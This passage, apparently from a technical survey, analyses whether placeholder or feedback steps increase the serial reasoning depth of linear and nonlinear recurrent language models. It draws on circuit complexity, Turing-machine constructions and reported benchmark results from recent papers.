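Real models stack dozens of layers, and the argument about one fixed map applies only to the lowest, because only that layer receives the placeholder directly. The second layer receives the first layer's output, which depends on the first layer's state and therefore on the question. So the second layer's $A$ and $b$ can differ between questions and from one blank step to the next.

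Suppose the first layer holds a number that falls by 10% at each blank step, and the second layer keeps its state while that number is above 0.5 and erases it otherwise. If a question leaves the number at 1, the second layer erases its state on the seventh blank step, when the number falls from 0.53 to 0.48. If a question leaves the number at 0.6, the erasure happens on the second step. A single linear layer could not do this, because the time of the erasure depends on the content of the state.

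Even so, more blank steps do not produce a longer chain of nonlinear operations. Within a step, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and between steps it moves forward inside a layer. A processor can therefore finish the first layer for all the blank steps before it starts the second. One parallel scan computes the first layer's states at every step, and the processor converts them all to outputs at once. It then uses those outputs to compute all of the second layer's matrices at once and runs a second scan. A model with 24 recurrent layers needs 24 scans, however many blank steps it takes.

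The number of rounds inside each scan grows slowly. For 1,024 blank steps it is about 10 per layer, or 240 in total, and for a million it is about 480 in total. The nonlinear functions are all between the layers or in the computation of the gates, and any route from the question to the answer passes through a fixed number of them per layer. That limit already applied when the last token of the question arrived. Blank steps lengthen only the part of the route that runs from step to step within a layer, where the updates are linear and the scan can merge them.

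Blank steps may still be useful when layers are stacked. When the model reads the question's fifth token, the second layer has to set its gates using information from the first layer about only five tokens. During blank steps, the first layer has the whole question in its state and can pass it to the second layer again.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill et al.) discusses permutation-diagonal models, whose $A$ can send each row of the state to any other row in one step. A two-layer model of this kind could be constructed to search a puzzle during blank steps. The first layer stores the puzzle's links in separate rows, and each blank step moves every row up by one and the top row to the bottom. The layer always reads out the top row, so it passes the links to the second layer one at a time, over and over. The second layer has one row for each node of the puzzle, with a 1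 in the row of the node that the search has reached. When the link from $i$ to $j$ arrives, the second layer applies the matrix that moves the content of row $i$ to row $j$. The linear rule permits this matrix because it depends only on the link.

If every node has one outgoing link, each full pass through the list advances the search by at least one link, so a chain of four links in the worst order takes four passes. The model's accuracy would rise with the number of blank steps, and longer chains would need more of them, as one would expect of a model that reasons step by step. But a scan could still merge the whole search into a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

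This scheme works only if the puzzle is small enough for the first layer to have one row per link and the second to have one row per node. The second layer can't retrieve a particular link on demand, because no information passes back down to the first layer. It receives each link only when the first layer's cycle through the list reaches it. Training may never find such a scheme, but a rise in accuracy with blank steps in a linear model does not prove that the model's serial depth has grown.

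The results on rounding also hold for stacked layers. In ordinary models whose eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1, the layers settle from the bottom up, because once one layer's output is constant, the next layer receives the same input at every step, just as the first layer does on blank steps. With negative but real eigenvalues, the output of $L$ layers ends in a cycle whose length divides $2^L$, so two layers can cycle through one, two or four steps. The eigenvalue condition also applies to products of several matrices, so the limit does not cover a second layer that alternates between two reflections, whose product is a rotation.

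### Three classes of problems

Complexity theory generalizes these limits by sorting problems into classes according to the circuits that can solve them. Each input length $n$ has its own circuit, which is a network of simple gates. The number of gates may grow only polynomially, that is, no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The classes relevant here differ in how many levels of gates a circuit may have and in what the gates can do.

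| Class | Circuits | A problem in the class | Models within its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC0 | the same number of levels for every $n$; gates read any number of inputs and can take a majority vote | are more than half of these bits 1? | transformers, Mamba |
| NC1 | levels grow with $\log n$; gates read at most two inputs | where are five objects after $n$ swaps? | permutation-diagonal linear models |
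| PNC1 | levels grow with $\log n$; gates add, subtract and multiply whole numbers, and the answer is yes if the result is positive | is a given entry positive in the product of $n$ matrices of size 3 × 3? | all linear recurrent models |

Each class contains the one above it. Researchers generally believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it. PNC1 is probably only slightly larger than NC1. Merrill and colleagues point out that, at the text lengths current models use, ordinary circuits can simulate PNC1 circuits with about three times the depth.

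The proof that every linear recurrent model stays within PNC1 uses the same pairwise merging as the scan. Shallow circuits can compute the matrices and added terms from the inputs, and a model has a fixed number of layers, so the whole computation stays within PNC1.

DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can solve some of the hardest problems in PNC1. Merrill and colleagues constructed four-layer versions of both that multiply 3 × 3 matrices. They also trained models on products of up to 100 matrices and tested them on up to 300. With ordinary whole numbers, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 were nearly perfect at every length. Mamba did much worse, and the transformer's accuracy fell sharply beyond the training lengths, as the theory predicts for models confined to TC0.

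A complexity class only sets an upper limit on what a model can compute, so the model may still fail at easy problems in the class. For example, parity is in TC0, but ordinary Mamba cannot solve it for strings of every length.

It follows from the theorem that the limit for linear models still holds when blank steps are added. The theorem covers any input, including a question of $n$ tokens followed by $n^c$ placeholders for some fixed $c$. The circuit for this longer input has a depth that grows with $\log(n + n^c)$, which is at most about $c$ times $\log n$, so the depth still grows with $\log n$. Its size is polynomial in the input length, and therefore also in $n$. The placeholders never change, so their values can be built into the circuit as constants, which gives a PNC1 circuit for the original question. For example, adding a million placeholders to a 1,000-token question makes the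 input about a thousand times longer, but the base-2 logarithm of its length only goes from about 10 to about 20, so the circuit is roughly twice as deep.

The inference fails if the number of blank steps grows exponentially with the question's length, but a 100-token question would then need about $10^{30}$ of them. The inference also depends on the update rule being linear, because a nonlinear network with enough numerical precision can use polynomially many blank steps to solve problems that probably lie far outside PNC1.

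### What placeholder tokens can add

Placeholder tokens can let a transformer solve more problems while staying within TC0. Without them, the amount of work it does is limited by some fixed power of $n$, and TC0 contains problems that need higher powers. Placeholders give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. *Olmo Hybrid* builds on an earlier result that idealised transformers with polynomially many placeholders solve exactly the problems in TC0. The depth of the computation is still set by the number of layers.

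Hybrid models gain more from placeholders. Merrill and colleagues prove that with polynomially many placeholders, a model with attention and gated DeltaNet layers can solve every problem in NC1. The proof uses Barrington's 1986 theorem that any NC1 problem can be rewritten as a long series of swaps of five objects, whose final arrangement gives the answer. At each placeholder position, the attention layers attend to the question and compute which swap belongs there. The DeltaNet layers, with negative eigenvalues, then carry out the swaps in order.

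One consequence is that a hybrid with enough placeholders can evaluate logical formulas of any length made of "and", "or", true and false, whereas a transformer cannot, assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. The upper limit for padded hybrids is again PNC1, apart from a technical condition on how regular the circuits must be.

This is the best theoretical result for placeholders in a model with linear recurrent layers, but it is not evidence that a model can think from its hidden state alone. The construction works only because attention fills each placeholder with different information from the prompt before the DeltaNet layers process it.

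For purely recurrent models, the paper's result is negative and doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. Merrill and colleagues consider recurrent networks, linear or nonlinear, whose numeric precision grows with $\log n$, so the hidden state holds a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. Some problems require the network to remember about $n$ bits from the first part of the input while it reads the second. Examples are checking whether the second half of a string repeats the first, and evaluating a formula with its operators written first, where the network has to remember every operator whose values it hasn't finished reading. No network of this kind can solve these problems at every length. Adding polynomially many placeholders doesn't help, because lengthening the input to $n^c$ increases the state only by a factor of $c$, since $\log(n^c) = c \log n$.

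DeltaNet can solve one of the hardest problems in PNC1 but cannot evaluate formulas, a problem in the smaller class NC1. "Hardest" means that every problem in the class can be translated into this one, but a model must be able to do the translation to benefit from it. In the hybrid, the attention layers do this by looking back at any part of the question. A purely recurrent model has no component that can.

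In practice the limit depends on the size of the state. Each gated DeltaNet layer of Olmo Hybrid stores about 550,000 numbers, or roughly 1 megabyte. A standard attention layer would store 512 megabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens. Merrill and colleagues also trained much smaller models to recall one bit from a list. The purely recurrent model was always right with 32 bits, but its accuracy fell to 83% with 64 bits and 68% with 128. Guessing would give 50%. The hybrid made no mistakes at any of these lengths. Adding blank steps after the list would not recover the bits that the recurrent model lost while reading it.

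## How nonlinear updates and fed-back outputs make extra steps count

In a linear layer, blank steps do little because the matrix that multiplies the state depends on the placeholder, not on the state. A designer can remove this limit by making the update nonlinear or by feeding the model's output back to the lowest layer as its next input.

### Following a pointer through a table

Suppose a network has read a question and its hidden state now holds a table (1 → 4, 4 → 2, 2 → 5, 5 → 3 and 3 → 1) and a pointer at 1. At each blank step, the network looks up the pointer's position in the table and moves the pointer to the number it finds there. The pointer moves to 4, 2, 5 and 3, then returns to 1 at the fifth step.

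Let $M$ be a 5 × 5 matrix with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if the table sends $j$ to $i$, and zeros elsewhere. Let $p$ be a list of five numbers with a 1 at the pointer's position. Each step leaves $M$ unchanged and computes

$$p_{t+1} = M p_t$$

This looks like the linear rule, but $M$ is now part of the state because it differs from question to question, so the network is multiplying one part of its state by another.

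No single linear layer can do this, because under any update of the form $AS + b$, two pairs of states that have the same sum before the update also have the same sum after it. Suppose the table above has its pointer at 1, and a second table, which sends every number to itself, has its pointer at 4. After one step both pointers are at 4. Exchanging the starting pointers leaves the sum of the two starting states unchanged, but after one step the pointers are at 2 and 1, so the sums no longer agree.

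A network that can replace negative numbers with zero avoids this difficulty because, when all the numbers are 0 or 1, the product $M_{ij}\,p_j$ equals $\max(M_{ij} + p_j - 1,\ 0)$. The network computes 25 of these terms and adds up five for each position of the pointer.

Even so, following many links through a fixed table doesn't require many serial steps. A nonlinear network could replace $M$ with $M^2$ at each blank step, which a linear one cannot do. The table would stay the same size, and after ten steps a single lookup would cover 1,024 links. The example therefore shows that nonlinear blank steps can compute something new from the question, but a thousand lookups don't amount to a thousand steps of serial depth.

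### A process with no known shortcut

Rule 110 is a better test of serial depth. It is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all change together. Each cell's new value depends on its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour:

| Left, cell, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

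Starting from 00001, with zeros beyond both ends, the row becomes 00011, 00111, 01101 and then 11111. A recurrent network can keep one cell in each entry of its state and compute a new row at every blank step. If $l$, $c$ and $r$ are the three old values, the new value is

$$c + r - \max(c + r - 1,\ 0) - \max(l + c + r - 2,\ 0)$$

Doubling does not help here, because the table for the combined rule grows exponentially with the number of steps. The one-step table has 8 entries. After two steps, each cell depends on five of the original cells, so a two-step table needs 32. A ten-step table needs about two million entries, and a thousand-step table needs $2^{2001}$.

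Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can simulate any computer program, and Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later proved that predicting it is P-complete. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. A P-complete problem is a problem in P for which a drastic parallel speed-up would give a similar speed-up for every problem in P. Most researchers doubt that such a speed-up is possible, but nobody has ruled it out.

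### Turing machines in a hidden state

A state with 1,000 entries can hold a row of at most 1,000 cells in this way. To get past this limit, a network can store an unlimited number of symbols in the digits of a single number. In 1995 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag published a proof that a recurrent network of fixed size can use this method to carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape of symbols and reads or rewrites one cell at a time, following a finite list of rules.

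The proof cuts the tape at the head and treats the two halves as stacks, where the machine can only take the top symbol. It encodes each stack as a number $q$ between 0 and 1, written in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. For example, a stack with a 1 on top of a 0 is $\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} = 0.8125$. The network needs only sums, multiplication by constants, and a function "clip" that raises negative numbers to 0 and lowers numbers above 1 to 1.

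| Operation | Arithmetic | Result for the stack 0.8125 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top symbol | $\mathrm{clip}(4q - 2)$ | 1.25, clipped to 1 |
| Remove a 1 from the top | $4q - 3$ | 0.25, a stack holding only a 0 |
| Put a 0 on top | $q/4 + 1/4$ | 0.453125 |
| Put a 1 on top | $q/4 + 3/4$ | 0.953125 |

To move the head one cell to the right, the network removes a symbol from the right-hand stack and puts one on the left-hand stack. It stores the machine's current rule state as zeros and ones. At each step it computes every possible next stack and uses clip to cancel all but the correct one. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that a network of 886 units can simulate a universal machine, which can run any program.

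They had to assume unlimited numerical precision, because each symbol on the tape takes up two binary digits. They also had to assume that the network could keep running after the input ends. The network receives the question one symbol per step. After that, the input lines carry only zeros, and the network keeps updating itself until an output line signals that the answer is ready. These are blank steps in the strict sense, and they predate the survey's clause about self-iteration by thirty years.

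### How much depends on steps after the input

In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill and colleagues adapt this construction to modern complexity classes. Their Theorem 1 states that for any machine with several stacks, there is a one-layer nonlinear network that accepts the same strings. However, the proof as written makes one update per input symbol, and the network's answer is defined as its output at the last symbol. This covers a machine that finishes as soon as it has read the input, but a machine that needs longer would require more updates than the input symbols provide.

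In Corollary 2, blank symbols appended to the input give the network enough time to solve a P-complete problem. A stack machine can solve the problem in at most $n^c$ steps on a question of length $n$, so each question is followed by $n^c$ blanks, and the network continues the computation while it reads them. This requires polynomial precision, meaning that the number of digits in the network's state may grow as a power of $n$.

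One detail of the proof needs repair, because Merrill and colleagues encode their stacks in base 2. In that encoding, the value of a stack with a 0 on top of many 1s can be arbitrarily close to the smallest value of a stack with a 1 on top. A fixed network of this kind computes a continuous function, so it cannot reliably tell the two cases apart. Siegelmann and Sontag's base-4 encoding leaves a gap between them, so the conclusion still holds.

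The other main result uses logarithmic precision, which is closer to real hardware. The relevant class is L, the set of problems a program can solve with about $\log n$ bits of working memory while rereading the question freely. Theorem 2 gives a one-layer nonlinear network that solves an L-complete problem, a version of path-finding where each node has at most one outgoing link and the links arrive in order of their starting nodes.

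The network only has to store the furthest node it has reached. Suppose it starts at node 1 and reads the links 1 → 3, 2 → 4 and 3 → 5. For each link, it subtracts the link's starting node from its current position and checks whether the result is zero. The first link matches, so the position becomes 3. The second does not match, so the network restores its position to 3. The last link matches and takes it to 5. The check for zero is a nonlinear function of the state, and each check depends on the results of the earlier ones.

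This construction makes all its updates while reading, so it is evidence for the value of nonlinear depth across input tokens, but not for the value of extra steps after the input ends. If the links came in arbitrary order, the network would have to store the whole list, which does not fit in about $\log n$ bits, and blank steps could not recover the lost links. The proof that the ordered problem is as hard as the general one repeats the list of links many times, which is closer to rereading the question than to computing without input.

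| Result | Precision of the state | What the network can solve | When the updates happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag | unlimited | anything a Turing machine can | during the question and for as long as necessary afterwards |
| Corollary 2 | polynomial | a P-complete problem | during the question and on blank symbols after it |
| Theorem 2 | logarithmic | an L-complete problem | only during the question |

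### Finite precision, noise and training

Real networks have fixed, finite precision. A state of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible values, and blank steps apply the same function each time, so after at most $2^b$ steps the state must return to an earlier value and repeat from there. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that nonlinear recurrent networks with finite precision are equivalent to finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states and no tape. Finite precision especially limits the stack encoding. Language models often compute in a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits, which is enough for a stack of four symbols.

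For reasoning, however, the repetition is a weak objection, because a row of 1,000 cells, with one cell per entry, has about $10^{301}$ possible values, and no model will run for that many steps. Finite precision rules out Turing-completeness, as it does for every physical computer, but a thousand blank steps of Rule 110 can still provide about a thousand steps of serial depth.

Noise is more damaging to the stack encoding, because removing a symbol multiplies the number, and any error in it, by four. An error of one millionth grows to about 0.26 after nine removals, which is more than the gap of 0.25 between stacks with a 0 on top and stacks with a 1. Storing one symbol per entry avoids this, since a nonlinear update can remove small errors at each step, which a linear update cannot do. For example, the function $\mathrm{clip}(3x - 1)$ turns anything below 1/3 into 0 and anything above 2/3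 into 1.

The most serious objection is that a network may be able to represent a computation that training never finds. These proofs use hand-chosen weights. In training, the learning signal has to pass back through the same function at every blank step, so it can easily fade to nothing or grow out of control. Small errors also add up. If each step of a learned procedure is right 99% of the time, only about 37% of runs finish a hundred steps without a mistake.

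Mishra and colleagues found a clear gap between what a model can represent and what it learns, which in this case favoured nonlinear networks. They trained models to track three objects through 128 rearrangements and tested them on up to 512. A gated DeltaProduct with two updates per token can represent the task exactly, but it was close to perfect only up to 256 rearrangements. Their own nonlinear design and a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM) stayed at 99.5% or above throughout.

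### What nonlinear networks learned

Merrill and colleagues also trained models on ordered path-finding, using 70,000 graphs with up to 100 nodes, and tested them on graphs with up to 300. They claim in the introduction that only nonlinear networks perform well on this task, but in their results all the models (a transformer, Mamba, DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and a nonlinear network) were accurate at the sizes used in training. On larger graphs, the nonlinear network remained nearly perfect, while the others' accuracy dropped substantially.

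This agrees with the theory, although theorems about unlimited lengths don't predict the size at which a particular model will fail. But on products of 3 × 3 matrices, which linear models can handle in theory, the nonlinear network did only about as well as DeltaNet and RWKV-7, both with ordinary whole numbers and with remainders after division by a fixed number.

No model in these experiments received extra steps after the question. Larger graphs gave the networks more updates, but also more tokens to read. The results support the claim that nonlinear updates can perform a long chain of dependent operations, but they don't show whether a network would learn to continue the chain without input tokens.

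### Scaling up a nonlinear recurrence

Nonlinear networks lost out to linear ones partly because they trained slowly and partly because they predicted text less well. Mishra and colleagues attribute the poorer predictions mainly to small states. A traditional nonlinear network keeps a vector, while Mamba-2 and DeltaNet keep a matrix that can hold far more. Their design, M²RNN, combines a matrix state $H$ with a nonlinear update:

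$$Z_t = \tanh(H_{t-1} W + k_t v_t^\top), \qquad H_t = f_t H_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) Z_t$$

The function tanh maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1, and $W$ is a learned matrix. The gate $f_t$, which depends only on the input, sets how much of the old state is kept.

When the input is a constant placeholder, $k$, $v$ and $f$ stay fixed, but tanh still acts at every step, so no scan can merge the steps exactly. The update limits what these blank steps can compute, because multiplying $H$ by $W$ on the right mixes numbers only within each row. In a state with 64 rows of 16 numbers, one of the sizes the paper discusses, the steps therefore run 64 separate small networks in parallel. A table stored in some rows and a pointer stored in another could not interact within the layer.

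As a language model, M²RNN is competitive. Mishra and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, of which 1.1 billion are active for any token, on 100 billion tokens. They measured perplexity, a score of prediction error in which lower is better, on text from Wikipedia:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 13.73 |
| M²RNN | 13.80 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.89 |
| GRU | 14.80 |
| Hybrid with attention and gated DeltaNet | 13.51 |
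| The same hybrid with one M²RNN layer | 13.07 |
| The same hybrid with five M²RNN layers | 12.85 |

M²RNN reached its score with a state about a third the size of those in the linear models. Replacing a single layer in a hybrid slowed training by at most 6%, so a developer could add some nonlinear recurrence to a large model with little slowdown. The results show that nonlinear layers are practical again, but they do not test extra steps, because these models still make one update per token.

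Training remains the main obstacle to using nonlinear layers throughout a model. A linear model needs a number of parallel rounds proportional to 16 to 20, while a nonlinear network with logarithmic precision needs a number proportional to 256 to 400, according to Merrill and colleagues. Methods that approximate a nonlinear network by repeated linear steps try to approach this figure, but Mishra and colleagues argue that running the network in order may be faster, because nobody knows in advance how many repetitions the approximation will need.

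### Sending the output back to the bottom

A stack of linear layers can also become nonlinear without any change to its update rule. During blank steps, the lowest layer always multiplies its state by $A(c)$. A feedback step replaces the placeholder $c$ with $y_t$, the vector that the top layer has just produced, so the lowest layer computes

$$S_{t+1} = A(y_t)\, S_t + b(y_t)$$

The vector $y_t$ depends on the states of all the layers, including $S_t$, through the nonlinear functions between them. The lowest layer therefore multiplies its state by a matrix computed from that state.

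Feedback makes the pointer example easy. A DeltaNet layer can store the table as associations, for example with the vector for 1 as a key and the vector for 4 as its value. The model queries the layer with the vector for 1, gets the vector for 4, and feeds it back to the bottom as the next query. Each feedback step follows one link, and the layer's state does not have to change, because the output vector holds the pointer. Without feedback, the two-layer search in the previous section had to wait for each link to come up.

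The fed-back vector also works as a state in its own right. Even if every recurrent layer did nothing, the ordinary nonlinear layers between them would turn $y_t$ into $y_{t+1}$, which is the kind of update that the Turing-machine constructions need. (The normalisation in real models, which rescales vectors between layers, would complicate an exact construction.)

With feedback, the scan no longer works across the steps, because the first layer cannot begin its next update until the top layer has finished the current one. A thousand feedback steps through 24 layers require 24,000 layer computations in sequence, compared with about 240 rounds for a thousand blank steps. A linear model can still process the question in parallel if it uses feedback only afterwards, whereas a nonlinear network has to process the question in order. For the linear model, fifty silent steps after a long question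 would add 1,200 layer computations in sequence.

### From Coconut to recurrent transformers

Most experiments with feedback steps use transformers. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), the Coconut paper, starts from problems with written solutions. At each stage of training, it replaces one written reasoning step with a fixed number of feedback steps. The objective trains the fed-back vectors only to help the model predict what follows, not to encode the removed text.

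*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes Coconut as appending each new vector to the sequence, so the model can attend to the question and all its earlier latent steps. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* accordingly classes Coconut as a method that extends depth, not one that relies on a hidden state carried along the text. Later work has been more sceptical of what such vectors contain. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) cites audits that found high accuracy without latent reasoning, and *MUX* (2026) cites analyses in which latent steps served as placeholders or exploited shortcuts.

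A feedback step after every word makes a model much harder to train, because each position has to wait for the one before it. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) approximate this feedback in *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*. They first process all positions in parallel without feedback. Then they pass each position's output to the next position and process everything in parallel again, repeating this one to four times. Only positions near the start of the text receive exactly the feedback they would get in normal use. The model is therefore trained on short chains of feedback but used with chains as long as the text.

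Their models, built on transformers with 0.8 and 1.3 billion parameters, always pass the final vector for one word into the computation of the next. Huang and colleagues then added silent steps between the words. They measured bits per byte, the average amount of information needed to correct the model's predictions for each byte of text, so lower is better. For the smaller model they obtained:

| Silent steps per word in training | Tested with 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
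|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, at random | 0.794 | 0.783 | 0.792 | 0.809 | 0.835 |
| 0, 1 or 2, at random | 0.789 | 0.778 | 0.776 | 0.782 | 0.787 |
| A separate model for each number | 0.798 | 0.786 | 0.779 | 0.779 | 0.779 |

One silent step improves the model's result to 0.783, close to the 0.780 of a version with twice as many layers. It uses about 48% fewer parameters than that version. With equal training compute, the model with one silent step reached 0.718 and an ordinary transformer of double depth reached 0.717, although the ordinary transformer was trained on about twice as much distinct text.

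However, models trained with three or four steps were no better than those trained with two, and running more steps than a model was trained with made its predictions worse. The model trained with at most one step did worse with four steps than with none. If the models had learned a procedure they could simply repeat, the extra steps should have done less harm. Average prediction quality may also be a poor test of long chains of steps, because most words in ordinary text don't need them. Huang and colleagues leave reasoning tasks for future work.

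Huang and colleagues also tested whether the chain from word to word matters by cutting the feedback from each silent step to the next word while keeping the silent steps. The score worsened from 0.783 to 0.792. They take this as support for carrying the state forward, but do not claim that greater depth is the whole explanation.

### Feedback without silent steps

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study reasoning more directly in *T²MLR*, but with feedback only at ordinary tokens. Their transformer sends a vector from a later layer to an earlier layer at the next token. The hardest synthetic test begins with a dictionary that assigns a random four-letter string to each of the 120 arrangements of five objects. The model then reads a series of rearrangements and, after each one, has to give the current arrangement and its string.

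Neither an LSTM nor a standard transformer learned this, even with more than twice as many training steps. The LSTM's nonlinear update is well suited to tracking the objects, but the network would have to fit the whole dictionary into its state. The transformer can use attention to look things up in the dictionary but has too few layers to track a long series of moves. The feedback model can do both, and it was nearly perfect on series of the same length as those in its training data.

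Cai and colleagues also added the feedback path to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained it further on mathematics. The model scored 39.9% on GSM8K, compared with 35.8% for the same model given the same further training without feedback. On MATH-500, it scored 18.0% compared with 12.8% (90 problems compared with 64). They do not report how much these scores vary between training runs.

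In smaller models, feedback through only six of the 30 layers averaged 44.1% on seven language benchmarks, compared with 43.4% for feedback through all 30, 43.3% for pause tokens and 42.8% for the plain transformer. These differences are small, and training with feedback took two to four times as long. Cai and colleagues report that an ordinary transformer trained for the same length of time can outperform the feedback model on such benchmarks. Feedback therefore makes more sense when efficiency in running a model matters more than efficiency in training it.

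A limited search in October 2026 found no published test of feedback steps in a purely recurrent Mamba or RWKV model. The search did not cover hybrids, so relevant experiments may exist. The closest earlier design is the Recurrent Delta Net, which Kazuki Irie and colleagues introduced in 2021. It uses a layer's previous output to help compute the next key and value, but only at ordinary tokens. The results from transformers may not apply to purely recurrent models, because these models cannot attend to the question again at every feedback step.

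## Memory updates as gradient descent, and experiments on replaying the context

The hope for self-iteration in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* comes from an analogy with training, not from Turing machines or feedback from the top layer. In this analogy, the hidden state is a small set of weights, each update is a step of gradient descent on them, and more steps bring them closer to the best solution. If the analogy holds, reading a longer text should deepen a model's reasoning without adding parameters.

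The analogy between memory updates and gradient descent is mathematically sound, at least for DeltaNet. The inference from better optimisation to better reasoning is weaker, because the updates optimise the recall of stored pairs.

### The delta rule as a training step

Like an ordinary weight matrix, the state matrix of a recurrent layer multiplies a vector (the query) and returns another. Training sets the numbers in an ordinary weight matrix, and they stay fixed when the model is in use, but the layer rewrites its state matrix at every token. Researchers therefore call such a state *fast weights*. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1992 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber for this idea.

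In DeltaNet, a query with a token's key $k$ should return its value $v$. The current state $S$ returns $S^\top k$, so a natural measure of the error is

$$\ell(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert S^\top k - v \rVert^2$$

Gradient descent computes the direction in which this error rises fastest and moves $S$ a short way in the opposite direction. Here the gradient is $k\,(S^\top k - v)^\top$, and a step of size $\beta$ gives

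$$S - \beta\, k\,(S^\top k - v)^\top = (I - \beta k k^\top)\,S + \beta\, k v^\top$$

The right-hand side is exactly DeltaNet's update, so the writing strength $\beta$ is also the learning rate. If $k$ has length one, multiplying the new state by $k$ shows that the step multiplies the recall error by $1 - \beta$. Song and Chen (2026) point out in *One Token, Many Lessons* that, for keys of any length, the error shrinks whenever $\beta \lVert k \rVert^2$ lies between 0 and 2.

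Other gradient-state models vary this scheme. TTT (test-time training) applies plain gradient descent to its state, which in one version is a small neural network with a hidden layer instead of a matrix. Titans adds momentum, a running total of past gradients that keeps the weights moving in their previous direction. ATLAS measures the error over a window of recent tokens and converts the gradient into a step with Muon, an optimiser that makes the step about equally large in every direction.

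For speed, these models usually compute the gradients for a whole chunk of tokens at once, all from the state at the start of the chunk. With chunks of 1,000 tokens, a text of a million tokens gives only 1,000 sequential updates. The survey describes one method whose chunks range from thousands of tokens to more than a million. The number of tokens can thus greatly overstate the number of sequential steps.

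### Descent needs a target

The error $\ell$ depends on the key $k$ and value $v$, which the layer computes from the current token. Without a token, there is no error to reduce. In the lowest layer, a placeholder supplies a fixed key and value, so the objective is only to recall that value from that key. The layer can do this perfectly without getting any closer to answering the question. In higher layers, the key and value may depend on the question because they are computed from the output of the layers below, but only training could make them useful.

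Momentum lets the memory in Titans keep changing without a target. Suppose a designer sets the gradient to zero, switches off forgetting, and keeps 90% of the momentum at each step. Each new change to the memory is then 0.9 times the one before, and together the new changes add up to nine times the last change before the gradient was set to zero. They all move the memory in the direction that earlier tokens set, so a single step nine times as large as that last change would have the same effect, and the extra steps add no serial depth.

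In the neural-network version of TTT, the gradient through a hidden layer depends nonlinearly on the current weights, so blank steps do not merge into one matrix as they do in DeltaNet. This removes one obstacle to deeper computation, but each step still trains the small network to return the placeholder's value. That training also changes the network's other associations. Nothing in the objective makes those changes useful, and they may damage what the network had stored.

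### Repeating one pair and revisiting several

Now suppose the layer does have a pair from the question and writes it several times with $\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}$. As with a repeated placeholder, each write halves the recall error, from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25, and a single write with a larger $\beta$ would reach the same error. The repeated writes make the memory of one fact more accurate but add no new facts to the state.

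Going back over several pairs achieves more, because their keys usually overlap. Take the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, with the single numbers 1 and 0 as their values. Starting from an empty state and writing with $\beta = 1$ gives:

| Pair written | State | Recall under the first key (should be 1) | Recall under the second key (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| second | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
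| first again | (1, −0.48) | 1 | 0.22 |
| second again | (0.87, −0.65) | 0.87 | 0 |

Writing the second pair introduces error in recalling the first, and each further round removes part of that error. The state approaches $(1, -0.75)$, which returns both values exactly. These rounds count as refinement in the survey's sense, but each one needs both pairs again. The layer can't recover the pairs from a state that has mixed them together, so it has to reread the text or keep a separate list of them.

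MesaNet goes straight to the end of this process. Its objective adds up the errors on all the pairs so far, with less weight on older ones, and it computes the best possible fit at every token. To do this, each layer keeps two matrices. One accumulates products of values and keys, $G = \sum v k^\top$, and the other accumulates products of keys with themselves, $H = \sum k k^\top$ (leaving out the weights). The layer then answers a query $q$ with

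$$G\,(H + \Lambda)^{-1} q$$

where $\Lambda$ is a small learned matrix that keeps the calculation stable. The layer finds $(H + \Lambda)^{-1} q$ by the conjugate gradient method, which approaches the solution step by step. Von Oswald and colleagues normally used 30 steps.

MesaNet therefore already iterates many times between one token and the next, using only its state and the current query. The iterations refine the answer to that query and leave the stored matrices unchanged. Further iterations eventually stop helping. When the model stopped iterating once the error was small enough, it performed as well as with 30 steps while taking about nine on average.

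No amount of descent on an objective can do better than its optimum, so MesaNet gives a rough idea of how much a model can gain from more descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens, changing only the layer that carries information along the text. Their average scores, in per cent, were:

| Benchmarks | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | MesaNet | Transformer |
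|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts from the text | 40.5 | 39.5 | 41.8 | 52.3 |
| "Global reasoning" | 43.9 | 44.8 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| "Local reasoning" | 51.6 | 50.8 | 50.5 | 51.6 |

The advantage over gated DeltaNet is 2.3 points on recall and 0.2 on global reasoning, compared with 3.3 and 0.7 in models with 400 million parameters. The "global" benchmarks are ones where a longer attention window clearly helps, such as predicting the last word of a passage or answering questions about a story. They do not vary the number of dependent steps, so they are a weak test of reasoning in the sense used here. The "local" benchmarks are weaker still, since a transformer that could attend to only four tokens scored 49.6% on them. Because of the extra solving, a Mesa layer also needs about $k$ times as much arithmetic as a simple linear layer, where $k$ is the number of solver steps.

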